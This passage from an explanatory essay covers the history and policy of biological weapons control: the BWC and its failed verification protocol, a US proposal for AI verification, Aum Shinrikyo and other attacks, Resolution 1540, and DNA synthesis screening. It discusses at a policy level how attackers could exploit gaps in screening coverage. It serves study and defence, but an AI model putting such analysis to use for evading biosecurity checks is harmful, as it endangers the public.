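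That September the three governments agreed to open their biological sites to one another. They planned to begin with civilian sites, at short notice and with few limits, and then to work out rules for military ones. The two sides visited each other's civilian sites in 1993 and 1994. American and British visitors saw buildings and equipment that made little sense for medicine, and heard explanations they didn't believe. Russian visitors asked to see private drug companies and suggested that these, too, looked suspicious. The two sides never agreed on terms for military sites, and the visits gradually stopped. Western inspectors have still not been inside Russia's main military biological laboratories.

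Successive American governments have continued to voice doubts about compliance. According to The Washington Times (2025), the State Department's 2025 compliance report raised concerns about Russia, North Korea, Iran and Chinese military research. These are one government's assessments of its rivals, and no independent party can test them.

### Ending smallpox with a violator

In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed to the World Health Organization's assembly in Minneapolis that the world eradicate smallpox. He quoted Thomas Jefferson, who had told the inventor of the vaccine that future generations would know the disease only from history. The assembly adopted the plan the next year. The Soviet Union gave more than a billion doses of vaccine over two decades, and an American, D. A. Henderson, led the intensified campaign that began in 1967, when smallpox was still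 killing about two million people a year. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, two years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect.

All this time the Soviet military was keeping smallpox as a weapon. According to Alibek, it came to prefer a strain from India, where Soviet staff had been helping to eradicate the disease. Eradication also made the weapon more dangerous, because countries stopped vaccinating and a growing share of the world's population had no immunity. Today only two laboratories officially hold the virus, one in Atlanta and the other at a Siberian institute that used to belong to Biopreparat.

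If Western governments had learned about Biopreparat in 1973 and broken off health cooperation in protest, the weapons programme would very probably have continued. It needed nothing from the health campaign except perhaps a strain of virus that was circulating widely at the time anyway. The campaign would have lost its largest supplier of vaccine, which would have harmed people in Ethiopia, Bangladesh and Somalia.

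Cooperation with a violator worked in smallpox eradication for fairly ordinary reasons. The Soviet Union wanted smallpox gone because travellers kept bringing it back into the country. Laboratories in Canada and the Netherlands tested donated vaccine, so they would have caught a donor who sent poor batches. Field workers searching villages could see whether the disease was still there. The programme could therefore work without trust in Soviet intentions, whereas members of the weapons treaty had only each other's intentions to rely on.

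But good conduct in one area was no evidence of good conduct in the other. An observer in 1975 who judged the Soviet Union a responsible actor because of its vaccine would have been badly wrong about what its laboratories were doing.

### The quarrel over inspections in 2001

The treaty's members began studying verification in 1991 and negotiating a protocol, a legally binding addition, in 1995. By spring 2001 the chairman had a complete draft. Under it, governments would have declared their biodefence programmes, their most secure laboratories and certain production plants. A new organisation would have visited randomly chosen declared sites and asked for clarification where a declaration looked odd. A member that accused another of a violation could have requested an investigation of a suspicious facility or an unexplained outbreak.

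In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and said that no rewording would make it acceptable. In December it proposed ending the negotiations. Other governments also objected to parts of the text, but most had wanted to finish it.

The United States argued first that the protocol would miss cheats. A cheating state would declare only innocent sites, its weapons laboratory could be small and look like any other, and passing inspection would make it appear compliant. Inspectors might also learn drug companies' trade secrets or which diseases American troops were poorly protected against. American officials worried, too, that the draft would weaken export controls, since states that wanted dual-use equipment had pressed for language treating refusals to supply it as a breach of Article X.

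Supporters replied that imperfect inspection is still worth having. A government that cheats and expects inspectors has to invent a cover story, falsify records, train staff to lie, and keep the secret work away from its best-equipped sites. Each of these costs money and means more people who might reveal the secret. Guthrie argues more modestly that routine visits encourage governments to keep their declarations accurate and their own rules up to date.

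If each visit independently has a 10% chance of exposing a violation, five visits have a 41% chance between them (1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41), which is a serious risk for a government with a lot to lose. If outsiders think there is a 20% chance that a country is cheating and five such visits find nothing, by Bayes' rule their suspicion should fall only to about 13%. The Americans were therefore right that clean inspections would prove little, but their opponents were also right that weak inspections could still deter cheating.

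The calculation holds only if each visit is a separate chance of finding the secret laboratory. If the laboratory is somewhere no inspector will ever go, a hundred visits are no better than one. The power to investigate accusations therefore mattered a great deal, and Sverdlovsk is a useful example. A team allowed into the city in the summer of 1979 could have done what Meselson's team did thirteen years later.

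Both sides of the debate over whether inspections work can cite Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors there had powers no treaty would grant, yet for four years Iraq denied ever having made biological weapons. The inspectors kept comparing the country's imports with what its hospitals could have used, and found that the imports were too large. In July 1995 Iraq admitted producing biological agents. A month later, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected, it admitted having put them into weapons. Sceptics can point to the four years of denial, but the inspectors had established that Iraq produced the agents before he defected, mostly by using paperwork.

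A quarter of a century later, inspections could still miss cheats. Equipment has become smaller and more common, and more countries have skilled biologists, but analysts also have better tools. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, describes an AI model that flags bacteria whose "fingerprint" differs from the expected one, which might mean that someone has swapped in a harmful strain. The model helps only if inspectors have a sample, so it would strengthen inspections without replacing them. CBW Events reported that delegates at the 2025 talks generally accepted that no system would be perfect, but left open how close to perfect it would have to be.

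The argument that inspections would expose trade secrets looks weaker than it did. Chemical weapons inspectors have visited commercial plants since 1997 under rules that let owners conceal what isn't relevant, and the chemical industry has tolerated this. Biology is harder because a company's secret may be the organism itself, which an inspector could take away on a swab. Rules on sampling could prevent much of that. Biodefence is a more difficult problem. A government has good reasons to hide its weak points, but secret research also makes other governments suspicious.

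The Soviet Union faced few consequences for Sverdlovsk, for a reason unrelated to any of the American objections. A protocol would have made exposure more likely, but any penalty would still have depended on whether powerful states were willing to impose one on another powerful state.

### The Working Group

Members put verification back on the agenda only in December 2022, when their five-yearly review conference set up a Working Group to propose ways of strengthening the treaty. The conference also decided to develop two permanent bodies, called mechanisms. One would advise members on new science, and the other would organise help with peaceful biology under Article X, such as training and equipment for poorer countries.

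Many members had no plans to build biological weapons and expected shared technology under Article X in return for joining the ban. Exporters such as Australia and the Netherlands insist on the right to refuse sales that could help a weapons programme, while Iran and others say that refusals and sanctions break the treaty. Restrictions meant to improve *biosecurity* therefore conflict with these members' main reason for belonging. *BWC Article X* (2025), a preprint, notes that with no protocol and no institution, each state decides for itself what the article requires. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, found transfer controls still "deeply contested" in August 2026.

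The group decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision. In late 2024, Russia blocked a plan to adopt the two mechanisms early. The group then missed its target of finishing in 2025, and Russia blocked the agenda of the annual meeting that was to follow. Iran had already used the consensus rule to weaken the results of the last two review conferences. The United States has also been an obstacle. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) records that, at the August 2026 session, the United States objected to letting donors that are not member states, such as the European Union, pay into a fund for poorer members. It also questioned wording about "legally-binding" verification, and both it and Iran asked for more time over the same paragraph.

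Even so, members have made much progress on the text. Drafts show formally agreed passages in green and passages agreed in informal talks in yellow. Together, these passages made up about 60% of the text at the start of the February 2026 session and 75% at the end, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026). After the August session, the treaty's secretariat put the figure at 93.5%.

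That percentage counts words, and some of the hardest passages are still open. Members have yet to settle what consensus will mean in the new bodies, how much the annual meeting may decide, and parts of the dispute about sanctions. Green text also binds no one until members adopt the whole document. On the first day in August, several delegations refused in the formal meeting to accept paragraphs they had approved informally, and the chairman ended the day's session early.

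The group has five working days left, in a final session from 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, told colleagues on his final working day in Geneva that "if we don't find an agreement, the whole process risks imploding" (CBW Events, *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections*, 2026). He was optimistic that they would find one. Guthrie thinks that after a failure many governments would be unwilling to spend another four years on talks, and he has heard individual delegates wonder aloud about moving the work elsewhere, perhaps to the Geneva Protocol.

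Even if adopted, the draft would only create another working group to discuss how to verify compliance. Delegates in 2025 envisaged the group meeting for twenty days a year. Guthrie expected it to report to the review conference after next, in about 2032, and hoped real negotiations would follow. On that timetable, inspections would begin at least sixty years after the treaty took effect.

### The American proposal for AI verification

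On 23 September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the treaty "by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This was a surprise because the US government had blocked the 2001 protocol. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) urged treaty members to worry less about the details of the idea and more about using the political opening.

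The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), by a researcher with 29 years' experience of the treaty's meetings, reports that few details of the plan followed. Washington published no working paper. On 15 December, Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, spoke at a lunchtime event in Geneva and listed things AI might do, including helping members fill in their annual reports, flagging worrying research, and spotting outbreaks early. He raised verification in his last paragraph, but didn't mention AI there. When someone from a non-governmental organisation asked how an AI system could be made ready for verification and how people could come to trust it, the speakers avoided the question.

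By August 2026 the aim had shrunk further. The programme for that month's session, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), includes an event run by the United States and Germany on "near-term, practical applications of AI" in carrying out the treaty, with more ambitious uses to follow once models and data improve. *Preventing biological weapons proliferation* (March 2026), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, had found that nobody had yet used AI tools even for the treaty's routine reporting.

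An AI model that compared declarations with scientific papers, trade data and satellite pictures might notice what a handful of officials would miss, much as the inspectors in Iraq found the truth in import records. But somebody would have to agree to supply the data and let inspectors visit when the model found an anomaly. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* points out that AI cannot create a verification system that members haven't agreed to. Guthrie also asks whether governments would accept an accusation from a system that cannot show how it reached its answer, a question the accused government would certainly raise.

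### Did the treaty restrain anyone?

The case for the treaty is that biological weapons never became a normal part of national arsenals, as many experts had feared, and no government today admits to wanting them. CBW Events gives the convention "a major part" of the credit. Even the Soviet Union implicitly acknowledged the norm by lying about its programme. It had to disguise its factories as drug plants and could never openly threaten anyone with the weapons they made, which removed much of the weapons' political value. When Pasechnik revealed the programme, Britain and the United States could hold Gorbachev to the treaty, and Yeltsin had a specific violation to admit.

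The opposing view is that most states did not want weapons so slow and so likely to rebound on their user. President Nixon's advisers told him much the same in 1969, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter a major attack. The timing of the American decision supports this view. Scoop's *Commemorating The 50th Anniversary Of The Biological Weapons Convention* reprints an American statement that the country renounced biological weapons before anyone had negotiated the treaty. If so, the treaty can't have caused the American renunciation.

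The history of chemical weapons suggests that biological weapons mostly stayed out of war in good part because commanders found them awkward to use, and not only because of the norm against them. The same 1925 protocol banned the use of both kinds, and disgust at both runs deep. Yet Iraq used poison gas on a large scale in the 1980s, and Syria used it even after joining a chemical weapons treaty that has inspectors, which the biological treaty lacks. Commanders found gas useful because it works within minutes and stays roughly where the attacker puts it.

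But this can't be the full explanation, because some governments wanted biological weapons. The Soviet Union, a member of the treaty, had tens of thousands of people working on them. South Africa's apartheid government, also a member, ran a small secret programme in the 1980s. Iraq had signed but not ratified the treaty when it built its own. The treaty failed to stop any government known to have had a strong interest in these weapons.

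If the treaty restrained any governments, they must have been ones that were only mildly tempted. A middling power with worried generals and a decent pharmaceutical industry could have started a programme in the 1980s as a cheap substitute for a nuclear one. If it had signed the treaty, it would have needed secrecy, a cover story and scientists willing to break the law, all for a weapon of doubtful value. These obstacles plausibly tipped a number of decisions, but this is very hard to prove because governments seldom keep records of programmes they never started. Most likely, the treaty and the weapons' poor military value both discouraged governments, and the treaty had an effect only because the temptation was weak.

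This makes the past fifty years less reassuring than they look. If new techniques made biological weapons easier to control, as Borkar and her co-authors fear, more governments would be strongly tempted to acquire them, and the treaty has a bad record of restraining such governments. The treaty applies to people who want mass death only through Article IV, which requires members to police their own territory, and nobody checks how well they do that either.

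## Aum Shinrikyo and the duty of states to stop private attackers

Japan joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1982 and, as Article IV requires, made it a crime that year for anyone in the country to produce biological weapons. In 1990 members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, drove trucks around the Tokyo area, spraying what they thought was a deadly toxin near the parliament, the Imperial Palace, Narita airport and two American naval bases. Nobody fell ill, and the police noticed nothing. In 1995 the sect released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway.

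### From yoga school to apocalypse

Shoko Asahara, a partly blind acupuncturist, started Aum as a yoga studio in the mid-1980s. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes its recruits as people who felt their lives lacked purpose. The sect had about 4,000 members in 1989 and about 10,000 in Japan by 1995. *Chemical/Biological Terrorism* (1996) put the Russian membership at three times the Japanese figure and the sect's assets at more than a billion dollars.

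In 1985 Asahara predicted an apocalypse that he and his followers could help avert. He later taught that the apocalypse was inevitable and that only Aum's members would survive, and finally that they should hasten it. Bleek thinks this last change was triggered by the 1990 parliamentary election, in which Aum spent millions of dollars and won hardly any votes.

By then members had killed several people. When a follower accidentally drowned during a ritual in 1988, Asahara had the body secretly burned to avoid attention. The dead man's best friend tried to leave the sect, and members strangled him. In November 1989 they murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer acting for members' families, with his wife and baby son. Each crime made it harder for those involved to leave. Only about a dozen people, all close to Asahara, carried out the attacks. Other members worked in the weapons buildings, probably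 often without knowing what the buildings were for.

Aum's final doctrine made it a malicious actor in the strict sense, because its goal was mass death, but its two deadliest attacks also had narrower purposes. In June 1994 members released sarin, a nerve agent, in the city of Matsumoto. According to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo’s legacy of toxic terror*, the targets were three judges hearing a case against the sect. The judges survived, but eight other people died. Before the subway attack of 20 March 1995, Asahara learned that the police were about to raid the sect, and he apparently hoped the attack would disrupt them. It killed 12 people, and more died later of their injuries. The Los Angeles Times (2001) puts the number of injured at more than 5,500, but another count is just under 3,800, of whom nearly 1,000 needed hospital treatment.

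A negotiator who had settled the court case might have prevented the Matsumoto attack, but would not have changed what Aum ultimately wanted.

### Why the biological programme failed

Between 1990 and 1993 Aum repeatedly tried to kill people with botulinum toxin and anthrax bacteria, but caused no known human illness. Japanese investigators later concentrated on the chemical weapons, which had killed people, so for years outsiders knew little about the biological ones. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2011) supplied much of the missing information in *Aum Shinrikyo*, after interviewing and writing to former leaders of the sect, some on death row. The study was published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and Richard Danzig was a former US Navy secretary.

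Aum probably never had a dangerous strain of either organism. One member fell into a vat of the supposed toxin, nearly drowned, and showed no signs of poisoning. Bleek adds that even with a dangerous strain, several later obstacles would probably have stopped the sect. But Aum's incompetence needs explaining, because it had millions of dollars, years to work, and members with scientific training.

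Part of the explanation is skill. Seiichi Endo, who led the biological work, had trained with viruses but had little practice with bacteria. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," Danzig said, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Scholars call this *tacit knowledge*, know-how that people learn by practice and cannot get entirely from written instructions. Danzig thought chemical weapons depended on it less.

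Aum was also badly organised for research. Its senior leaders did much of the work themselves, even driving the trucks, and exaggerated their progress to please Asahara. They were easily distracted. Some went to Serbia to search the inventor Nikola Tesla's papers for earthquake machines, and the sect bought land in Australia hoping to find uranium. *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* suggests that cults may be the groups least suited to such a programme, because sound scientific judgement is hard to sustain among paranoid and sometimes violent people.

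Secrecy made Aum's other problems worse. In the second edition of their study, Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) found that Aum kept the work among a few trusted leaders, which cut it off from people with useful skills. It also avoided buying microbes from the collections that supply legitimate researchers, presumably because the police could have traced a purchase. Ordinary record-keeping may therefore have helped prevent Aum from getting dangerous strains without any supplier having to refuse an order.

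Asahara concluded from the failures that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. Aum put more effort into chemical weapons, which fits the first section's argument about denial, and its two sarin attacks killed about 20 people. But it had returned to biology in 1992 and again in 1993 after earlier attempts had failed. Danzig found this persistence striking. Failures discouraged Aum only slowly, partly because its leaders kept hiding them from one another.

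### Why the police did not act sooner

Danzig and his co-authors call the police's pursuit of Aum "remarkably lax". After Sakamoto and his family disappeared, investigators found an Aum badge in their home but did not solve the case for almost six years. In 1993 neighbours of an Aum building complained of a foul smell, and officers took samples that nobody tested until after the subway attack. After the gas attack in Matsumoto, the police suspected a local man whose wife had been left in a coma by the gas. Late in 1994 they found chemical traces of sarin near an Aum compound but did not raid it.

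VICE reports that the Japanese police used to avoid religious groups because the state had abused its power over religion before 1945. Aum was a registered religion and readily accused its critics of persecution. Local police forces also investigated separately, so none had all the information. The law was another obstacle, because Japan did not make producing sarin a crime until the month after the subway attack.

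Yet ordinary policing had a large effect when it happened. In 1990 officers arrested three Aum leaders for fraud over a land purchase. The officers knew nothing about the weapons, but the sect thought a raid was coming and took apart its chemical and biological facilities. It did not seriously resume the biological work until 1992.

Aum fits poorly with the first section's model, in which the threat of punishment has no effect on someone who accepts their own destruction. Aum's leaders expected to survive the end of the world and did not want to spend it in prison, so a fraud investigation in 1990 delayed them by nearly two years. In 1995, however, the expectation of a raid helped bring on the subway attack. One difference is that Aum had no working weapon in 1990. It is hard to be sure from only one case, but this suggests that waiting for conclusive evidence can make police action more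 dangerous. Bleek similarly argues for responding firmly to a group's early crimes, before it attempts worse ones.

Japan executed Asahara and twelve of his followers in 2018. The authorities still watch two successor groups. Ian Reader, a specialist on Aum, told VICE that the groups were small and inefficient, and that security agencies had used the memory of Aum to seek more control over religion. The police missed a dangerous sect before 1995, but if they watched every sect, most of the people they watched would be harmless.

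### Two smaller attacks

In 1984 a group of Rajneeshees, followers of an Indian guru who had built a commune in Oregon, contaminated food at ten restaurants in a nearby town with salmonella. They made 751 people ill, but nobody died. They wanted to keep local voters at home so that the commune's candidates could win a county election. The commune had also brought in homeless people to vote for those candidates. When officials blocked that scheme, the commune gave up on the election and did not repeat the poisonings. These attackers had a specific goal and stopped once they could no longer achieve it, so they resemble Stedman's limited spoilers more than they resemble Aum.

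The attackers did not need much skill. Their commune's licensed medical laboratory gave outsiders little reason for suspicion, and health officials at first blamed poor hygiene among restaurant workers. A local congressman publicly accused the commune, but few people took him seriously until a year after the attack, when the guru accused his former secretary.

The anthrax letters of 2001 came from someone far more capable. They went to American news organisations and two senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The FBI spent years investigating the scientist Steven Hatfill, and the government later paid him a settlement of millions of dollars. The FBI then investigated Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick and had been helping with the case. Ivins killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. The Justice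 Department concluded in 2010 that he had acted alone. A National Academy of Sciences panel found the following year that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to establish where the anthrax came from, and some of Ivins's colleagues never believed he was guilty.

If the FBI was right, Ivins was an insider like the technician in the first section. Investigators suggested that he wanted to revive support for his vaccine work. Some of the letters told readers to take penicillin, which suggests that the sender wasn't trying to kill as many people as possible. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts later concluded that his medical history should have kept him from getting clearance, so better vetting might have stopped him. The government responded to the attack by spending much more on biodefence, which improved its defences but also gave more people access to dangerous organisms.

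| | Aum Shinrikyo | Rajneeshees | Anthrax letters, on the FBI's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Mass death, mixed with self-protection | To win a local election | Support for a vaccine programme |
| Ability | Ample money, little relevant skill | Enough for a simple poisoning | Expert, with an excellent laboratory |
| Trust | Police were reluctant to investigate a religion | A medical laboratory looked normal | An employer had vetted and cleared him |
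| Deaths from biological agents | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Aum, the group most determined to kill large numbers of people, had the least success with biological weapons, and the person with the most skill seems to have had a limited aim. Neither case shows what someone with Aum's intent and an expert's training would do.

### What Resolution 1540 requires

Before 2004 the main treaties on weapons of mass destruction dealt mostly with governments, and countries differed greatly in how far they policed private groups. The attacks of September 2001 made this look dangerous, as did the discovery of a private network, run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, that sold nuclear technology. On 28 April 2004 the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* gave every state three duties concerning nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. A state must:

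- give no support to private groups or individuals who try to get or use these weapons
- pass and enforce laws that forbid them to do so
- control materials that could go into such weapons, by keeping track of them, guarding them, and policing borders and exports

The resolution defines a non-state actor as any person or group acting without a state's lawful authority. This includes a sect, but also a government scientist who attacks on his own initiative.

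Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) notes that the UN Security Council acted much faster than negotiators could have written a treaty. It used Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so its decision bound all UN members, even those that had never joined the weapons treaties. The drawback was that fifteen governments made rules for everybody. According to Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, the five permanent members discussed the text among themselves before bringing in the ten elected members. States with no part in writing the rules had less reason to feel committed to them.

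Every state must report to the 1540 Committee, made up of the Security Council's fifteen members, on what it has done. The first reports were due within six months. A small group of experts compares the reports and published laws with a long checklist, and the committee matches states that need help with states that offer it. Nearly all UN members have reported at least once. But the committee has no inspectors, and the resolution does not authorise anyone to use force against a state that does too little.

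The committee's original mandate was for two years. The Council renewed it in 2006 and 2008, extended it by ten years in 2011, and then granted two short extensions while a review ran late. In November 2022 the Council voted unanimously to extend the mandate until 30 November 2032, as the United Nations' *Security Council Extends Mandate of Committee Monitoring Nuclear, Biological, Chemical Weapons* (2022) records, but Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2022) describes the negotiations as difficult.

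Disagreements have continued since. In *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today*, a statement to the Council, Britain called for the immediate reversal of "any action that might hinder" the 1540 Committee's work. The committee's chair reported in November 2025 that full implementation "remains a long-term task". The next full review is due in 2027.

The duties are hardest to apply in biology. The resolution calls for "appropriate effective" measures without defining them. Governments can copy international agencies' standards for nuclear and chemical materials, but biology has no such agency. Biological materials are also harder to track. An inspector can weigh plutonium and notice if some is missing, but bacteria multiply, so someone can take a small sample and leave the original stock apparently untouched.

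Many governments have done little to control biological research that could be misused. The 2021 Global Health Security Index, produced by NTI and Johns Hopkins University, ranked 195 countries and found that 94% had no national oversight of dual-use research. This may be a sensible choice for a poor country with few laboratories and many sick people, since tighter controls would mostly benefit others. But it creates a *weakest-link problem*, in which everyone's protection depends on the least careful country. Aum had members in Russia, offices in Germany and the United States, and land in Australia, and a similar group today could work wherever controls were loosest.

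Even full compliance on paper might not have stopped Aum. The resolution would probably have helped with sarin, because a law against making it would have given the police grounds to act on the traces they found. But Japan already had a law against biological weapons, and its capable police force had samples of Aum's anthrax in storage and did not test them. It is much easier to record whether a country has a law than whether its police would search a religious building after neighbours complain about a smell.

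### Skill or numbers

Aum's failure is major evidence in a long dispute over how many people could carry out a biological attack. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a political scientist at George Mason University, argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that the difficulty lies mainly in hands-on skill and teamwork, so an attacker who has the right equipment and has read the right papers is still far from having a weapon. She compared the large Soviet and American programmes with those of Iraq, South Africa and Aum. Specialists learned from one another over years, and much of what they knew was lost when a team broke up. Even inside the Soviet programme, moving a process to a new site took time and required experienced people from the old one. A secret group faces greater difficulty because it cannot recruit openly or ask outsiders for advice.

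Esvelt and others reply that the barrier is getting lower. Techniques that only a few leading laboratories could once use become routine for graduate students, companies sell difficult steps as a service, and universities train more biologists every year. Esvelt worries that attackers may not need to do original research because responsible scientists will do it for them and publish the results. Aum's example does not reassure him much either, because the group recruited a trained virologist and the next group might recruit someone better suited to its plans.

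Much of the dispute is about whether tacit knowledge can be passed on without hands-on training. Manufacturers already build some of it into kits and machines. AI models may now supply some of the coaching a novice would once have needed from a colleague, and developers run trials to find out whether they do. But easier tools do not fix bad management. Even with better equipment, Aum's leaders would probably still have exaggerated their progress to Asahara.

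They also disagree about how far Aum's experience applies to other diseases. Botulism and anthrax do not normally spread from person to person, whereas Esvelt is mainly concerned with pandemics. Aum's failure is therefore weaker evidence about pandemics, though Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's points about teamwork and secrecy would still apply.

The anthrax letters offer some support to both sides. If Ivins sent them, he needed no team or conspiracy. But he had decades of practice and one of the best-equipped laboratories in the world, which is what an attacker needs according to the skill argument. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument is strongest when applied to outsiders who start from nothing, as Aum nearly did. It is much less reassuring about people who already have the skill, and Esvelt expects their number to keep rising. If it rose by 10% a year, it would double in a little over seven years.

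### What a quiet record can prove

After Aum, several prominent people predicted a mass-casualty attack with unconventional weapons within five or ten years. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) looked back at these predictions about 25 years after the sect was active. No private group has yet killed large numbers of people with a biological weapon, which is real evidence against the more alarming forecasts.

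The table gives the chance of seeing no such attack in the 31 years from 1995 to 2026, assuming that the chance of an attack is the same every year and that the years are independent.

| Chance of an attack each year | Chance of 31 years without one |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 4% |
| 1% | 73% |
| 0.1% | 97% |

The record all but rules out a 20% yearly chance of an attack and makes 10% unlikely. If the chance had been 50% in each decade since 1995, the probability of a record this quiet would have been about 12%. But the record does little to distinguish a yearly chance of 1% from one of 0.1%, since a quiet period is likely in both cases. People who think the threat is serious and people who think it is overstated disagree mostly about this range.

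The assumption of a constant chance is also doubtful. The early years are a poor guide to the present danger if more people can now carry out an attack than in 1995, and they may overstate it if the police and suppliers have become more careful.

The record of past attempts is even weaker evidence of how often a serious attempt would succeed. Aum is the only private group known to have pursued biological weapons on a large scale to cause mass death. If half of all such programmes succeeded, the first would still have an even chance of failing. Aum's many attempts hardly count as separate trials, because the same people kept making similar mistakes.

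Failed attempts may also go unnoticed. Investigators recognised Aum's biological attacks only after the subway attack led them to the sect, and the Oregon poisonings were mistaken for a hygiene problem for a year. Because a very large attack would be hard to miss, the known record probably includes every success on that scale but omits some failures. If so, more people have tried than anyone knows, and a smaller share of attempts succeed than it seems.

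Three decades without a large attack also cannot show how deadly one would be. The sarin attacks and the anthrax letters together killed about 25 people. At a yearly chance of 0.1%, an attack that killed 10 million people would average 10,000 deaths a year. If the worst realistic attack would kill only 10,000 people, the same chance gives an average of ten deaths a year.

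## Screening DNA orders when some sellers do not take part

Like the microbe collections that Aum Shinrikyo avoided, companies that make DNA to order keep records of their sales. Most of the large ones also check orders before shipping them, but smaller companies do so less consistently. An attacker needs only one seller willing to fill the order, so one careless seller can make the others' checks ineffective.

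### What a seller can see

DNA carries its instructions in the order of four chemical units called nucleotides, written as the letters A, C, G and T. A researcher can order a particular stretch of DNA instead of extracting it from a living thing. She sends the letters to a company, which builds the molecule and ships it to her. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* compares this to ordering any other laboratory supply. Drug companies, universities and contract laboratories buy most of the DNA sold this way. Some laboratories make their own DNA with a machine called a benchtop synthesizer.

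Biosecurity specialists call the sale of synthetic DNA a *chokepoint*, a step that most attackers must pass through and that a few suppliers control. A published sequence is only information until somebody makes the molecule. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* points out that the seller also learns from an order who the customer is and what they want. A glassware company, by contrast, learns almost nothing about what its customers intend.

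Screening DNA orders can't stop every attacker, because some don't need to buy DNA. If the FBI was right that Bruce Ivins sent the anthrax letters, he already had the bacteria at work, and a government can build its own DNA synthesis machines. DNA also has many suppliers, which causes most of the problems described below.

*DNA synthesis screening* means checking both the order and the customer for signs of danger. Software first compares the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, an expert decides whether to accept the order, ask more questions or refuse. The seller also checks that the customer exists, works where they claim to, and is not on a government list of banned buyers. A vaccine researcher can still buy DNA that matches a dangerous virus once the seller has confirmed her laboratory and purpose.

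Screening software raises many false alarms, partly because dangerous organisms share genes with harmless ones. But a false alarm usually means only some emails and a delay for the customer. Screening can therefore tolerate far more mistakes than the universal surveillance Bostrom considered, in which a mistake might mean a visit from the police. Screening is less effective against an insider like the technician in the first section.

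### The companies organise themselves

In 2002 scientists at the State University of New York built a working poliovirus from synthetic DNA. One of them told the *New York Times* that he meant it as a warning. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces what happened next. A few companies began checking orders voluntarily, but many did not. In 2006 a reporter for the *Guardian* invented a company and had a small piece of smallpox DNA, chosen to be as harmless as possible, delivered to a house in London.

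That summer seven firms formed a consortium to agree on common checks. They wanted to prevent misuse and hoped to influence regulation before a disaster led to bad laws. The consortium relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive. A second group, of German firms, then drafted a code under which a human expert would examine suspicious matches.

In July 2009 two of the largest manufacturers proposed a cheaper, faster but less thorough method. Software would compare each order with a preselected but continually updated list of dangerous sequences, and no expert would review the result. Critics objected that many firms already screened orders better than this, and the two manufacturers withdrew the plan by September. In November they joined three other companies to found the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose rules kept review by a human expert. Members also agreed to keep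 screening records for eight years.

Sellers are still under pressure to cut costs. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, said in an interview carried by KBIA, a public radio station, that the price of making genes keeps falling while the cost of screening stays roughly fixed. A highly paid employee has to spend time on each possible match. Suppose screening costs an average of $5 an order. That is 5% of the price of a $100 order, but 25% if competition brings the price down to $20. A seller that skips screening can then charge a quarter less than rivals that screen, and can also ship sooner.

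In *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, who heads a company that screens its orders, calls the consortium useful but "largely an honor system". He warns that firms that skip the checks may win the order. Such a firm is a defector, so a fine or the loss of its best customers could change its behaviour. Neither would deter a malicious buyer, so the law has to regulate the seller.

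The DNA synthesis industry would probably have two reasons to ask Congress to regulate it. If investigators traced a disaster to synthetic DNA, every seller would suffer, but only the careful ones pay to prevent it, and a law would make their competitors pay too. Regulation would also give large firms an advantage, because they can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, support mandatory screening but warn that it could entrench the biggest companies.

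Some people preferred voluntary standards because the technology changes quickly. *Double-Edged DNA*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, argued that regulations are slow to write and hard to modify, and that industry guidelines backed by government encouragement would work better. But voluntary guidance was also slow to change. The US health department issued its first version in 2010 and did not finish revising it until 2023.

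### How much one careless seller matters

If 80% of sellers screened orders and caught 90% of the dangerous ones they received, screening would stop 72% (0.8 × 0.9) of dangerous orders from buyers who picked a seller at random. The other 28% would get through. A buyer who knew which sellers did not screen could avoid screening by ordering from one of them.

The table shows how often a dangerous order gets through under different assumptions.

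| Sellers that screen | Dangerous orders they catch | Buyer picks at random | Buyer knows who does not screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 28% | 100% |
| 80% | 99% | 21% | 100% |
| 95% | 90% | 15% | 100% |
| 100% | 90% | 10% | 10% |

Better screening software helps little while a fifth of sellers don't use any. Even if the other four-fifths screened perfectly, 20% of randomly placed orders would go unscreened. Wider coverage helps more, but until every seller takes part, a buyer who knows which ones don't screen can order from them. This is the *weakest-link problem* again, and it applies more fully here than to national laws because ordering from another company is much easier than moving to another country.

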